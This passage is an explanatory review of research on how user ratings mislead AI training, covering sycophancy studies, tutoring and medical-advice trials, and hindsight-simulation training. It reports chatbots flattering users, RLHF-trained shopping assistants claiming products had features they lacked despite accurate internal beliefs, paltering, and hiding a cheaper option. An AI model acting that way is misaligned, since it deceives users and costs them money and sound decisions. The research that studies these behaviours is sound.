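In the third experiment, no one checked who had been at fault. Some participants may have had good reason not to apologise, and critical advice could have been bad for them. The experiments with imagined conflicts avoid this problem if the Reddit verdicts are reliable, but the participants' own relationships weren't at stake. All three experiments measured intentions right after the advice, so they can't show whether anyone later apologised. Other researchers have followed people for longer after they received personal advice (see "Trials that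 measured what users understood or gained").

### Whether people want to defer

Both studies rely on researchers' ideas about what is good for users. In the reward-model test, when a user left a value judgement to the assistant, a direct answer counted as disempowering, while a refusal, a question about the user's own values or a request for consent did not. But someone who has spent weeks thinking about leaving their job may want a plain opinion and find it patronising to be asked what matters to them. If so, their thumbs-up for a direct answer would be a good measure of its quality.

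Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that deference isn't harmful in itself, that adults sometimes choose to give others authority over them, and that the ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". They also accept that safety should come before empowerment for users in acute crisis. Outside such crises, they hold that people must discover their own values, a view they connect with the psychotherapist Carl Rogers. Someone who values following a religious teacher or family elders might disagree.

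Anthropic describes people as voluntarily giving up their agency, with Claude "obliging rather than redirecting". It concludes that making the model less sycophantic won't be enough, because users' behaviour is part of the problem. A critic could take this as evidence that users know what they're doing and that Claude should respect their choice.

The objection is weakest for false beliefs. A person who asks whether the police are watching them may enjoy being believed, but they presumably also want to know the truth. When users regret an action, they, not the researchers, have judged that something went wrong. But the study doesn't count the people who sent a message Claude wrote and were glad they did, so the regrets show that delegating can harm people by their own standards, but not that it usually does. Sharma and colleagues recommend interviewing users, which could help fill this gap.

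Even good advice might harm users if it gradually weakens their habit of deciding for themselves. The reader who doubted the prevalence figures also asked how to count such advice. Neither study measures this effect, and a thumbs rating wouldn't reveal it.

Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University raised a similar objection to the human baselines used by Cheng and colleagues in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science* in July 2026. Meng accepted that the experiments established a causal effect. But in a passage quoted by Simanaitis (2026) in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, Meng argued that highly rated online comments and expert responses may not reflect how people deal with each other in real life, where they flatter too. Meng also warned that making models less sycophantic could make them seem less empathetic and less useful.

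In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues replied that the right baseline depends on whether the user wants an adviser, a neutral outside opinion, an editor or an assistant, and that people often expect several of these from one system. They had chosen judges with no stake in the conflict because many users see AI as neutral. Judgements from paid online workers led to the same conclusion. They left open whether friends of the person asking would have given judgements closer to those of the models.

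Study 2a varied the tone of the replies separately from their content. A warm, informal tone made no significant difference to how far people felt in the right or how willing they were to make amends, so an assistant can apparently sound friendly without having the effects of flattery. But the warm tone didn't significantly raise quality ratings either, so users would probably still give lower ratings to an assistant that criticized them gently.

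Many participants didn't seem to recognise the flattering models' support as support, which is the best evidence against the idea that people knowingly choose it. They often called these models "objective", "fair" or "honest". The wording may explain this, since Stanford (2026) reports that the models rarely told users outright that they were right. When one user asked whether it was wrong to have spent two years pretending to a girlfriend that they were unemployed, the model replied that their actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

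Someone who asks a loyal friend for support knows to discount the answer a little. In study 2b, flattery had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective, which suggests that they didn't discount it. But the researchers didn't assign these perceptions, so people may have called the adviser objective because it had already persuaded them.

When people were told that a reply came from an AI, they trusted it less and rated its quality lower than when the same reply was attributed to a human, but it changed their views about as much. A label saying that the assistant tends to take the user's side might protect them better, but the experiments didn't test one. Until users can say which kind of help they want, a developer can't tell whether a thumbs-up came from someone who wanted comfort and got it or from someone who wanted a fair verdict and mistook flattery for one.

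## Trials that measured what users understood or gained

Three research groups measured how help affected people, rather than how people rated the replies. They ran randomised trials, which assign people to different kinds of help by chance, so that later differences between the groups can be attributed to the help and not to the sort of person who seeks it. Pupils sat a maths exam without assistance, members of the public decided what to do about a set of symptoms, and people who had discussed their own problems reported back weeks later.

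### Practising with a chatbot, then sitting an exam without it

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), published in the journal PNAS in 2025, reports the tutoring trial with nearly 1,000 pupils. The working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes four 90-minute maths sessions at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. A teacher reviewed a topic, and pupils worked through practice problems, then sat a closed-book exam in which each problem closely matched one they had practised.

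The classes differed only in how pupils practised. Some pupils had their books and notes. Others had a laptop with "GPT Base", a plain chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4. A third group had "GPT Tutor", which used the same model but with instructions to give hints and withhold the answer. Teachers had also given it the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes. Each chatbot score below is the average for pupils without a chatbot plus the estimated effect of that chatbot.

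| Practice with | Practice score | Exam score | What pupils believed, compared with the no-AI group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% | – |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% | Did no worse and learned no less |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% | Did significantly better |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% in relative terms and lowered exam scores by 17%. Given the standard error, the exam loss could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 30%. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores and barely changed exam scores. Users in both groups had inaccurate beliefs about their results.

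Bastani and colleagues conclude that most pupils were copying GPT-4's answers. Practice marks counted towards their grades, which gave them a reason to copy. GPT-4 was right only 51% of the time when the researchers sent it the pupils' most common message, "What is the answer?" But if its faulty reasoning had misled pupils, they should have done worse on the matching exam problems, and there was no clear sign of that. Its arithmetic slips also lowered pupils' practice scores about as much as its faulty reasoning did, although pupils know arithmetic well enough to catch slips if they read the solution.

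A more accurate model might have made the practice scores more misleading. On problems that GPT-4 always solved correctly, the researchers' estimates imply that GPT Base raised practice scores by 36 percentage points, about as much as GPT Tutor did. The estimated effect on the matching exam problems was still slightly negative (−3.5 points), though too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The researchers surveyed pupils after each session but did not report ratings of individual replies, so the effect of a rating-based reward has to be inferred. A reward based on how much pupils felt they had learned would probably have correctly ranked GPT Tutor above GPT Base, but it would also have credited GPT Tutor with learning that didn't happen and missed the harm from GPT Base. Ratings of single replies could easily have been a worse reward. A pupil who asks for the answer is satisfied to get it,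 while a hint leaves them with more work, so training on thumbs-ups could gradually teach a tutor designed to give hints to give answers instead.

A developer relying on practice scores would also have been misled, even though the practice problems had an answer key. Practice scores were higher with both chatbots than with books and notes, but exam scores were not.

More recent studies of learning have mixed results. In *Curriculum-Aligned Conversational AI to Support Pathology Self-Directed Learning in Preclinical Medical Students*, a small 2026 trial, students prepared one case with a custom chatbot and another in the usual way. They rated their understanding at 4.3 out of 5 with the chatbot and 3.9 without it, and teachers gave the chatbot-assisted work higher marks. Average scores on a later memory test were 1.7 and 1.5 out of 2, respectively, and the difference fell just short of statistical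 significance. A two-point test is too coarse to show much, but there was no sign of the harm that GPT Base did. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools earlier studies, found no significant difference in learning between studies that used GPT-3.5 and those that used GPT-4.

### Where the diagnosis was lost

Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues at the University of Oxford ran the medical trial and published it in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. 1,298 people in Britain had to work out what was wrong in a scenario and what to do next, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, *Study: AI Chatbots Regularly Give Wrong Health Advice* (2026). Some used a chatbot, and others used their usual sources, such as a search engine, the National Health Service website or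 their own experience. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models, which were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R.

| | Identified the condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People using a chatbot did no better than people using their usual sources. They named the problem correctly about 60 percentage points less often than the models did alone. The models were much worse at judging how urgent the problem was, so there was less room for a drop on that task.

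Part of the loss came from what people typed. CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, a reprinted New York Times article, describes a participant who reported severe stomach pains lasting an hour but left out details of their severity, location and frequency. The model suggested indigestion, but the correct answer was gallstones. The researchers attributed about half of the mistakes to users leaving out such details. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two people given the same scenario, bleeding on the brain, both mentioned a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The one who wrote "worst headache ever" was told to go to hospital, while the one who described a "terrible" headache was advised to lie down in a dark room.

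University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that the chatbots' replies often mixed good and bad recommendations, and that people struggled to tell them apart.

These losses multiply. In a made-up example, users mention the decisive details in 60% of conversations, the model then names the right condition 95% of the time, and users pick it out from the other suggestions 60% of the time. Users then end up with the right condition in 0.60 × 0.95 × 0.60, or 34%, of conversations. A perfect model would raise this to only 36%. An exam-style test measures the model's 95%, which has the least room for improvement in this example.

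The Oxford group found a sharp contrast between how people fared and how the models did on standard tests that involve no real users. One way to make such tests more lifelike is to use a simulated patient, a second language model that plays the person with the symptoms. This is a doubtful substitute for a real user. The model has the scenario in its prompt and tends to describe it in full, orderly sentences, so it may well volunteer a detail that a worried person would leave out. It may also be better at picking out the sound recommendation from a reply that mixes good and bad advice. A developer could instruct the model to be vague, but would first need to know what real patients are vague about.

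Ratings would probably have missed the problem too, but this is also an inference, because the trial's reported results cover people's decisions and not how much they liked the replies. The person told to lie down received calm, plausible advice that was easy to follow, with nothing to show it was dangerous. A doctor grading the transcript of the stomach-pain conversation would see only what the participant had typed, and might find indigestion a reasonable guess. A rubric like those in HealthBench would help only if its writer had foreseen the omission.

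Bean thinks chatbots should share the burden by asking follow-up questions, as doctors do. Whether ratings would encourage this depends on how users feel about getting several questions instead of an answer.

The participants worked from written descriptions of invented symptoms, so real patients might do better or worse. Real patients have no such description to consult, but they can say more about their symptoms when asked. The models have also changed since the trial. OpenAI told the New York Times that its current models are much better on health and roughly six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. Those claims rest on the company's own data and describe only how the models behave. Only another trial with real users would show whether people now make better decisions.

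### Acting on advice about one's own life

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 adults, broadly representative of the UK population, in July 2025. Most of them chose a problem of their own with health, work or relationships, rather than being given a scenario, and discussed it with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. A control group talked to the same model about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants returned to report what they had done and how they were.

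Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. People were about as likely to follow high-stakes advice as trivial advice, and over 60% followed it even when the stakes were highest. Those who discussed their careers were less likely to follow the advice than those who discussed their health. Giving the model background information about the person raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%.

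All of this evidence is self-reported, and some participants may have said what they thought the researchers hoped to hear. The quality of AI advice also affects whether people follow it. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few participants adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons.

The researchers combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep, work and social life into one well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, the change in this score was 0.09 less favourable in the personal-advice groups than in the hobby group. By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to 0.02 and was indistinguishable from zero. Luettgau and colleagues write both that discussing a problem initially made people feel worse and that talking about hobbies gave a temporary boost. Either effect would produce the early difference. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show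 whether people would have done as well with no conversation.

People who followed the advice reported better well-being than people who didn't. The same was true of people who followed hobby tips, and the gap was if anything larger. Perhaps acting on any suggestion helps, or perhaps people who were ready to change something were more likely to follow the advice and would have felt better without it.

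The advice may have been useful even though the trial found no lasting benefit. A broad well-being score that includes sleep and mood may not change when someone gets a sensible answer to a question about a contract. Good advice can also make life worse for a while, as when someone leaves a secure job for work they care about more. Well-being after three weeks is therefore another imperfect proxy for the value of the advice.

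### What ratings of personal advice would have rewarded

Participants rated the conversation immediately afterwards, including how concrete, safe and valuable the advice was and whether they intended to follow it. Luettgau and colleagues used these ratings mainly to predict who would act on the advice. Intention to follow it was a strong predictor, and finding it surprising was a weaker one. Ratings of concreteness, safety and value had no clear effect.

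The effect of training on such measures can only be inferred, and it depends on the measure. If the reward had been people's well-being at the end of the chat, talking about hobbies would have scored higher than talking about the problem, and an assistant could have learned to change the subject. If the reward had been people's intention to follow the advice, training would have favoured advice that people later act on. In an exploratory analysis, people more often followed advice from conversations in which the model flattered them or sought their approval. The kind of person who draws out flattery may also be more likely to follow advice, but rewarding the model when people follow its advice would reinforce the flattery whatever the cause.

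Asking users later doesn't necessarily make their feedback more informative. At the follow-up, the researchers asked whether the advice had made people feel better. Those who had followed it scored about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't, and the gap was practically the same for personal advice (1.00) and hobby tips (0.98). A developer using that question as a reward would have had little reason to favor personal advice over hobby tips.

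Expert grading was not a simple alternative, because experts' agreement was low. The researchers hired clinicians, career coaches and counsellors to judge how harmful sample replies were, and kappas within each field were between 0.11 and 0.35. A grading model built from the more consistent verdicts screened the live conversations and blocked the few replies it flagged as harmful, which a later manual review put at 0.09% of the total. The trial therefore tested GPT-4o with an extra filter, and it provides little evidence about what happens when people follow dangerous advice.

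### Longer trials and newer models

Other trials suggest that the result depends on what the chatbot is for and when researchers measure it. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), people were happier after five-minute chats with an AI than after writing about the same topics alone, but they gave their ratings right away. That gain may not last, since the early difference in the study by Luettgau and colleagues faded quickly.

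*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports more durable benefits from Flourish, an app built to support well-being. Over a semester, students with access to the app had more positive moods than a control group, and their loneliness fell faster. Repeated use of a purpose-built app is a different treatment from one conversation with a general chatbot, so the two results don't conflict.

In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (September 2026), participants spent ten days reflecting on their future, either with a GPT-4o agent or by writing in an online journal. Those who used the agent ended up less committed to their career plans. It is hard to tell from the average whether this was an improvement, because it could include both people who came to doubt a poor plan and people who lost confidence in a good one.

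Using a chatbot may also change the people whose ratings a developer collects. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a trial in which people talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. Before and after, they said whom they would choose to talk to about personal matters. The paper concludes that AI support shifts these preferences even in people who did not choose AI support. If so, an assistant's approval score could rise partly because users have grown used to it.

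These trials don't show whether the newest models do better. The September 2026 study used GPT-4o, which was already more than a year old when Luettgau and colleagues tested it. Developers have usually moved on to another model by the time researchers have followed people for weeks and published the results.

### Why later outcomes make difficult rewards

Some outcomes can be measured quickly. The maths exam came at the end of the same session, and a developer could in principle train a tutor on such scores, although doing so would reward what pupils remember for an hour rather than for a year. The results of advice take longer to appear, and if each round of training had to wait three weeks for them, 50 rounds would take almost three years.

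A large company could afford to pay participants for tens of thousands of conversations. Luettgau and colleagues paid at least £12 an hour, so each 20-minute conversation cost at least £4, not counting time spent on questionnaires. At £4 each, 33,000 conversations, one for each comparison prompt in the InstructGPT recipe, would cost £132,000. Keeping people in the study is harder than paying them. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), researchers recruited 2,539 people for a month, and only 981 finished. If people who got nothing from an assistant are more likely to leave, the results from those who stay will overstate its benefits.

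Other events can also affect people's well-being before it is measured. In the Flourish trial, loneliness fell in the control group too as students settled in, so a developer without that group would have credited the app with the whole decline. Randomisation removes this error from the average but leaves the noise in each person's result. In the study by Luettgau and colleagues, giving the model background information raised well-being at follow-up by 0.05 compared with withholding it. The reported interval implies that individual changes had a standard deviation of roughly 0.4. If those changes were normally distributed, comparing the improvement of one randomly chosen person from each condition would identify the better version only about 54% of the time.

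The result also belongs to a whole conversation, while training has to decide which individual replies to make more likely. If a conversation has 20 replies that contribute equally and independently to the outcome, and the rest of the person's life contributes four times as much variation as all the replies together, each reply accounts for 1% of the variation in outcomes, a correlation of 0.1. Detecting an effect that small with the usual statistical safeguards takes nearly 800 conversations, all containing the same choice between replies at a comparable point. In a conversation that ends well, the algorithm would also reinforce the other 19 replies, including any bad advice the person ignored.

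When replies are scored immediately, a developer can get around part of this by comparing many replies to the same message. That isn't possible with real outcomes, because each person can act on only one reply. But a developer can describe what would probably have followed from each reply and have people rate the advice with those consequences in mind (see "Rating advice after its consequences are shown").

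## Rating advice after its consequences are shown

Waiting weeks to learn how advice turned out makes training slow and expensive. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed simulating the outcome instead. A user asks an assistant for advice and decides what to do. A second model, the simulator, generates a likely result of that decision, and an evaluator rates the advice only after seeing this result. The rest of the training is the same as in ordinary RLHF.

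The researchers tested the method mainly in an imaginary online shop, where they could use a formula to calculate how good each purchase was. This let them compare ratings with outcomes across thousands of conversations.

### Foresight and hindsight value

Someone who rates advice as soon as they get it has to guess where it will lead. Liang and colleagues call the value they expect at that point the foresight value. The hindsight value uses the simulator's expectations instead. In simplified notation,

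foresight value = Σ b(s | c) · U(s, a)

hindsight value = Σ P(s) · U(s, a)

where s is one way the world might be, c is the conversation, a is what the user does afterwards, and U(s, a) is how well that turns out for the user. Both sums run over every possible s. The user's probability for s after the conversation is b(s | c). The simulator's probability is P(s), and it doesn't depend on c because the simulator never receives the conversation.

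Suppose a user needs an 8K television and the shop has none. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1, and no purchase 0. The user is 95% sure that anything the assistant says is true, and the simulator has accurate information about the shop's stock.

| Reply | What the user does | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of these has 8K | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Option A has 8K | Buys option A | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 | −1 |

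The false reply gets a higher rating than the true one immediately, but a lower rating after the simulation. The false reply raised the user's hopes, b, but left P unchanged. It could affect the hindsight value only through the user's action, which was a bad purchase.

The simulator doesn't have to be perfect. If it gave option A a 20% chance of having 8K, the false reply would score 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, which is still worse than the true one. Liang and colleagues argue that the method can work even when the outcomes come from the assistant's own model, because nothing the assistant writes to the user can change the simulator's mistakes.

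This argument applies only to false hopes that lead to bad decisions. An exaggeration that talks someone into a good purchase scores as well as the truth. The evaluators in the experiments saw both the conversation and the outcome and judged how satisfactory the service was overall, so a charming reply could still raise the score.

### Scoring a purchase

Each shopper in the experiments required one feature and could buy one of three products or nothing. Shoppers had to ask the chatbot for product information, because only it could see the list of each product's price and eight features, some of which were unspecified.

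The researchers scored each shopper's outcome using a measure they call true utility. A shopper scored −1 for buying a product that lacked the required feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price the shopper paid. If the lowest price for a suitable 8K television is $800, someone who pays $1,000 for one scores 0.8, and someone who pays $800 scores 1. This is a rough measure of utility because an unsuitable $600 television scores the same as an unsuitable $100 one, and a shopper who buys nothing scores 0 even if the shop had exactly what they needed.

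The training used no human ratings. Llama 3.1 70B, a large open model, played the shopper, simulated the outcome, and chose between the chatbots of two shops. For standard training it chose right after the conversations, while for hindsight training it was first told whether the product it had bought met the requirement. Each kind of training used 10,000 such comparisons.

The table shows results with a smaller model, Llama 2 7B, as the chatbot. The paper reports satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1, converted here to the usual 1 to 5.

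| Training method | When the simulated shopper gave feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediately | 4.9 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After the outcome | 3.8 | +0.18 |
| DPO | Immediately | 4.9 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After the outcome | 3.7 | +0.18 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell below zero. Since no purchase can score below −1, an average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated shoppers bought something unsuitable. Hindsight training scored only slightly above 0, the score a chatbot would get if it persuaded every shopper to buy nothing. Experiments with Llama 3 8B on restaurant recommendations and online courses showed the same pattern.

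The wording of the satisfaction question may have made the immediate ratings especially easy to inflate. The researchers told the simulated shopper to give 5 out of 5 for clear, accurate and highly helpful information. A shopper who can't see the product list can't check accuracy, so a confident false answer can seem to fit that description as well as a true one.

To test whether the simulated shopper behaved like a person, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of 10 pairs of conversations. The majority preferred the same shop as the model in all 10, and the model's purchases matched people's 95% of the time. The first result is encouraging but weak evidence, because a model that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still match it on all 10 pairs about once in 18 attempts.

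### What real shoppers decided

The researchers then recruited 200 people in the United States to use chatbots based on Llama 3 8B. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and the rest used one trained on hindsight feedback. Participants received a requirement, asked the chatbot about the feature or the price, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers counted a return as regret.

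| | Standard training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The averages and standard deviations in the paper allow a rough estimate of how many people bought an unsuitable product. If every suitable purchase scored close to 1, the share was about 47% among people who used the standard chatbot and about 6% among those who used the hindsight-trained one.

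People's immediate ratings of the two chatbots differed by only 0.05, which is well within chance for groups of 100. This is a problem for anyone who relies on such ratings to find misleading advice. However, the simulated shoppers had rated the misleading Llama 2 chatbots more than a full point higher, so the pressure towards false claims might have been weaker if real people had supplied the immediate feedback. The comparison isn't exact, because the chatbots differed and training used choices between two conversations, not separate ratings.

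Users of the hindsight-trained chatbot who gave higher immediate ratings tended to have made better purchases, but there was no significant relationship among users of the standard chatbot. This makes sense, because good news from an assistant is a sign that the purchase will go well only if the assistant is truthful and doesn't always give good news. So the reliability of users' ratings depends partly on the assistant they are rating, and training an assistant on those ratings can make later ratings less reliable.

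The study had 200 participants but covered only 10 shopping scenarios. The researchers had generated the chatbots' replies in advance, so the 10 people assigned to the same scenario and chatbot judged largely the same text. The researchers seem to have calculated the reported p-values, such as 4 × 10⁻⁸ for the difference in hindsight ratings, as if all the participants were independent. The true uncertainty is larger, although a difference of about one point on a five-point scale would probably remain significant under a stricter test.

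The participants also had little at stake. Most spent about five minutes on the task, for $1.10, and nobody spent their own money or received a television. They learned the outcome directly from the product list, so the study shows how a hindsight-trained assistant performs but not whether people find simulated outcomes believable.

### What a buyer never finds out

In an example the researchers present as a failure, a shopper wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. The hindsight-trained chatbot recommended A as the only suitable option, and the shopper bought it.

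This purchase scores 770/950, or 0.81, by the researchers' formula. But the shopper would learn only that the dishwasher had adjustable racks, as promised, and would have no reason to give a low rating. The chatbot was therefore not penalized for hiding option B. Liang and colleagues call this partial hindsight, because the shopper learns about the product they bought but not the others. When the researchers trained a chatbot with "oracle" hindsight, where the shopper gets the full information before giving feedback, utility and satisfaction rose together.

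In real life, an evaluator usually sees only the outcome of the choice a person made. A simulator can generate the outcomes of both leaving a job and staying, so the evaluator can compare them. In this way, simulated outcomes could be more useful than real ones, but the comparison's usefulness depends on how well the simulator predicts both.

### Knowing and not telling

In *Machine Bullshit*, the same Princeton group later looked more closely at what the standard chatbots had learned. The paper uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true. The group took the cheapest product in each of 1,200 shopping scenarios and varied what the chatbot knew about the feature the shopper wanted. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B claimed that the product had that feature.

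| What the product list gave | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The feature is present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The feature is unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The feature is absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers checked whether the model made false claims because training had damaged its ability to read the list. They asked it directly, in a multiple-choice question, and used the probability it assigned to the answer as a measure of its belief. Its beliefs had stayed fairly accurate, but its claims to shoppers no longer reflected them.

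They summarise this with a Bullshit Index,

BI = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between the model's probability that a statement is true and whether it asserts the statement. Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it also asserts the third, r falls to 0.58 and the index rises to 0.42. A model that always asserted the opposite of what it believed would score 0 as well, because its claims would still depend on its beliefs. The index measures indifference to truth, not lying. RLHF raised it by about 0.29.

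False claims increased most where the feature was unspecified. This case is the most like personal advice, where an assistant often lacks the facts needed to settle the question. The model's responses included an admission of not knowing in 62.3% of these cases before training and 9.7% afterwards.

An AI judge also labeled four kinds of misleading language, but these results warrant more caution. People who applied the same labels agreed with each other only slightly more than chance, scoring 0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge matched the majority of people 70–90% of the time, and always did so when at least 80% of them agreed.

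With these labels, the researchers estimated how much each kind of language was associated with a loss of utility. For paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, the loss grew from 0.49 before RLHF to 0.89 after. Some of this may reflect the products rather than the wording, because there is more reason to palter when a product lacks the feature, which is also when buying it does the most harm.

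The RLHF models came from the earlier shopping experiments, so these findings are not independent of the first study, and the training feedback again came from a language model. Paltering rose by 57.8% in the shopping scenarios but by only 7.9% on a new set of 2,400 scenarios covering 100 kinds of assistant. The paper also compares models before and after standard RLHF, so it doesn't show whether hindsight training would have kept the chatbot's claims tied to its beliefs.

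Philosophers disagree about whether the word fits language models. *Output first* (2026), a talk on this debate, defends an account based only on the text a model produces, not the process behind it. The four kinds of misleading language would fit that account, but the index wouldn't, because it depends on what the model would answer elsewhere. For training, this distinction matters less than the table above, which relies only on the product list and the chatbot's claims.

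### When the simulator is wrong

The shop was easy to simulate because the customer's requirement was fixed before the conversation began and the outcome depended on whether one product had one feature. When Liang and colleagues replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the chatbot's own much smaller model, utility under PPO fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

Someone deciding whether to leave a job to freelance has no product list. If their chance of success is really 30%, and success is worth 1, failure −1 and staying 0, then advice to resign is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. But if the simulator gives freelancers like this a 60% chance, the same advice scores 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, and training will favour it over advice to stay. The assistant can't change the simulator's mistake, but it can steer people towards whichever decisions the simulator overrates, and raising their hopes is an effective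 way to do that. The protection against false hopes therefore holds only where the simulator ranks the decisions correctly.

A simulator's mistakes are more likely to go unnoticed when it uses the same model as the assistant. If that model learned from overly optimistic articles about freelancing, the assistant would recommend freelancing and the simulator would predict that it goes well. An evaluator who saw only the advice and the simulated result would have no reason to object. A separate model might help, but different language models learn from overlapping text and may have the same bias.

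Consequences that take years raise another difficulty. Liang and colleagues prove that showing an evaluator N steps of the future brings the measured difference between two assistants within

γ^(N+1) · R / (1 − γ)

of the true difference. Here R is the most that the value of a single step can vary, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less each later step counts than the one before. If a step is a month, γ is 0.9 and R is 1, the possible error is 4.8 after six months and 0.7 after two years, compared with 9 for an immediate rating, where N is 0. The benefits of a career change might well arrive after the first six months, so a short simulation could favour staying. The theorem also assumes that the evaluator sees real outcomes and judges them correctly. It covers the cost of stopping early but not the cost of a wrong simulation, which is likely to grow as the simulation gets longer.

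Liang and colleagues accept that a simple query to a simulator may not capture long chains of cause and effect. They also suggest adding models of individual users, since the same outcome can suit one person and not another. Such models introduce their own errors. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) points out that a description of a user can look reasonable and still leave out what a simulator needs to reproduce that person's behaviour. Its method compares simulated users with a real conversation and rewrites the description to fix the differences. That works for chats, where there is a record of what people typed, but hardly anyone has a comparable record of what people did in the months after taking advice.

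The evidence for hindsight training still comes from one group. Liang and colleagues published the work in the *Findings* of the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, with the same three advice settings as before, and no independent replication seems to have appeared. The most relevant evidence beyond those settings comes from the group's tests on general benchmarks. After training only in the shop setting, the hindsight model averaged 50% accuracy on hallucination tests, compared with 44% for the original model and 43% after standard training. On a test of sycophancy, which measures how far answers shift to suit a user's stated preferences, the hindsight model scored 66.7%, the original model 68.5% and the standard-trained model 70.0%, where lower is better. Hindsight training in the shop setting therefore improved factual accuracy but did little to reduce sycophancy.

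### What counts as an outcome in grief

Someone whose father died two weeks ago may write to an assistant without stating a requirement or having a decision to make. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that companies should offer at least one optional mode trained for people's long-term well-being. They list results that such training could reward, including less regret, greater clarity, progress towards goals, better relationships and more accurate beliefs. Standard questionnaires can measure several of these.

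This method fits the parts of the conversation where the reply influences what the person does, as it does in the shop example. The person may ask whether to clear out the house this weekend or how to answer an angry message from a brother. A simulator could plausibly generate the person's regret at having given away their father's tools, or a quarrel that lasted for years, and an evaluator could rate the advice with that outcome in mind.

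A bereaved person often wants company, or permission to be sad, and then the reply matters because of how it makes them feel. The hindsight argument relied on keeping the conversation away from the simulator, but a simulator can't predict how a reply will make someone feel without reading it. Once it reads the reply, the reply can influence its prediction. If the assistant promises that the pain will be gone by spring, a language model asked to continue the story may well write that it is. The assistant would then be rewarded for creating false hope, which the method was designed to prevent.

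Keeping the reply out of the simulation doesn't help either. Grief tends to ease over time whatever a chatbot writes, so the simulator would produce much the same future for every reply. The evaluator would have only the replies to judge, as in ordinary RLHF.

It is also unclear which feelings should count as a good result. Anderson and colleagues note that discomfort can be part of long-term well-being, as when an athlete trains hard, and that people often get used to improvements that felt good at first. If someone cries after a conversation about their father, the conversation may have hurt them, or they may have needed it. Two evaluators who saw the same simulated evening could reasonably disagree, and the person might judge the conversation differently a year later.

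Anderson and colleagues suggest letting users choose whether the assistant carries out requests, thinks a problem through with them or challenges them. An evaluator would then know what kind of help the person had asked for, which is part of what the shopper's requirement provided, but still wouldn't know the outcome. Developers could also use simulation more modestly, to predict only what the person would write next, and compare the predictions with real conversations (see "Rewarding a reply by the conversation that follows").

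## Rewarding a reply by the conversation that follows

The value of a clarifying question depends on the answer it gets, which raters never see if they judge one reply at a time. Predicting the user's next message may be enough to judge the question, and is much easier than predicting the next year of the user's life.

Suppose someone asks, "How much notice do I have to give?" Half the people who write this mean their job, and half mean their flat. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, an assistant that guesses scores 0.5 on average. An assistant that first asks which they mean loses 0.1 for the delay but then answers correctly 95% of the time, so it averages 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85. A rater comparing the two replies sees a full explanation of notice periods at work next to a one-line question, and may well prefer the explanation.

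Asking isn't always better than guessing. If 90% of people meant their job, a guess would be worth 0.9. Asking also helps only if the assistant can use the answer. If it were right only 60% of the time after asking, the question would be worth 0.5, the same as a guess.

### Labels collected after the next turn

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspected that ordinary preference labels teach assistants to guess what users mean. In May 2024, they asked leading assistants who the highest-paid football player was. GPT-4 named soccer players and Gemini named an American football quarterback, but neither asked which sport the user meant.

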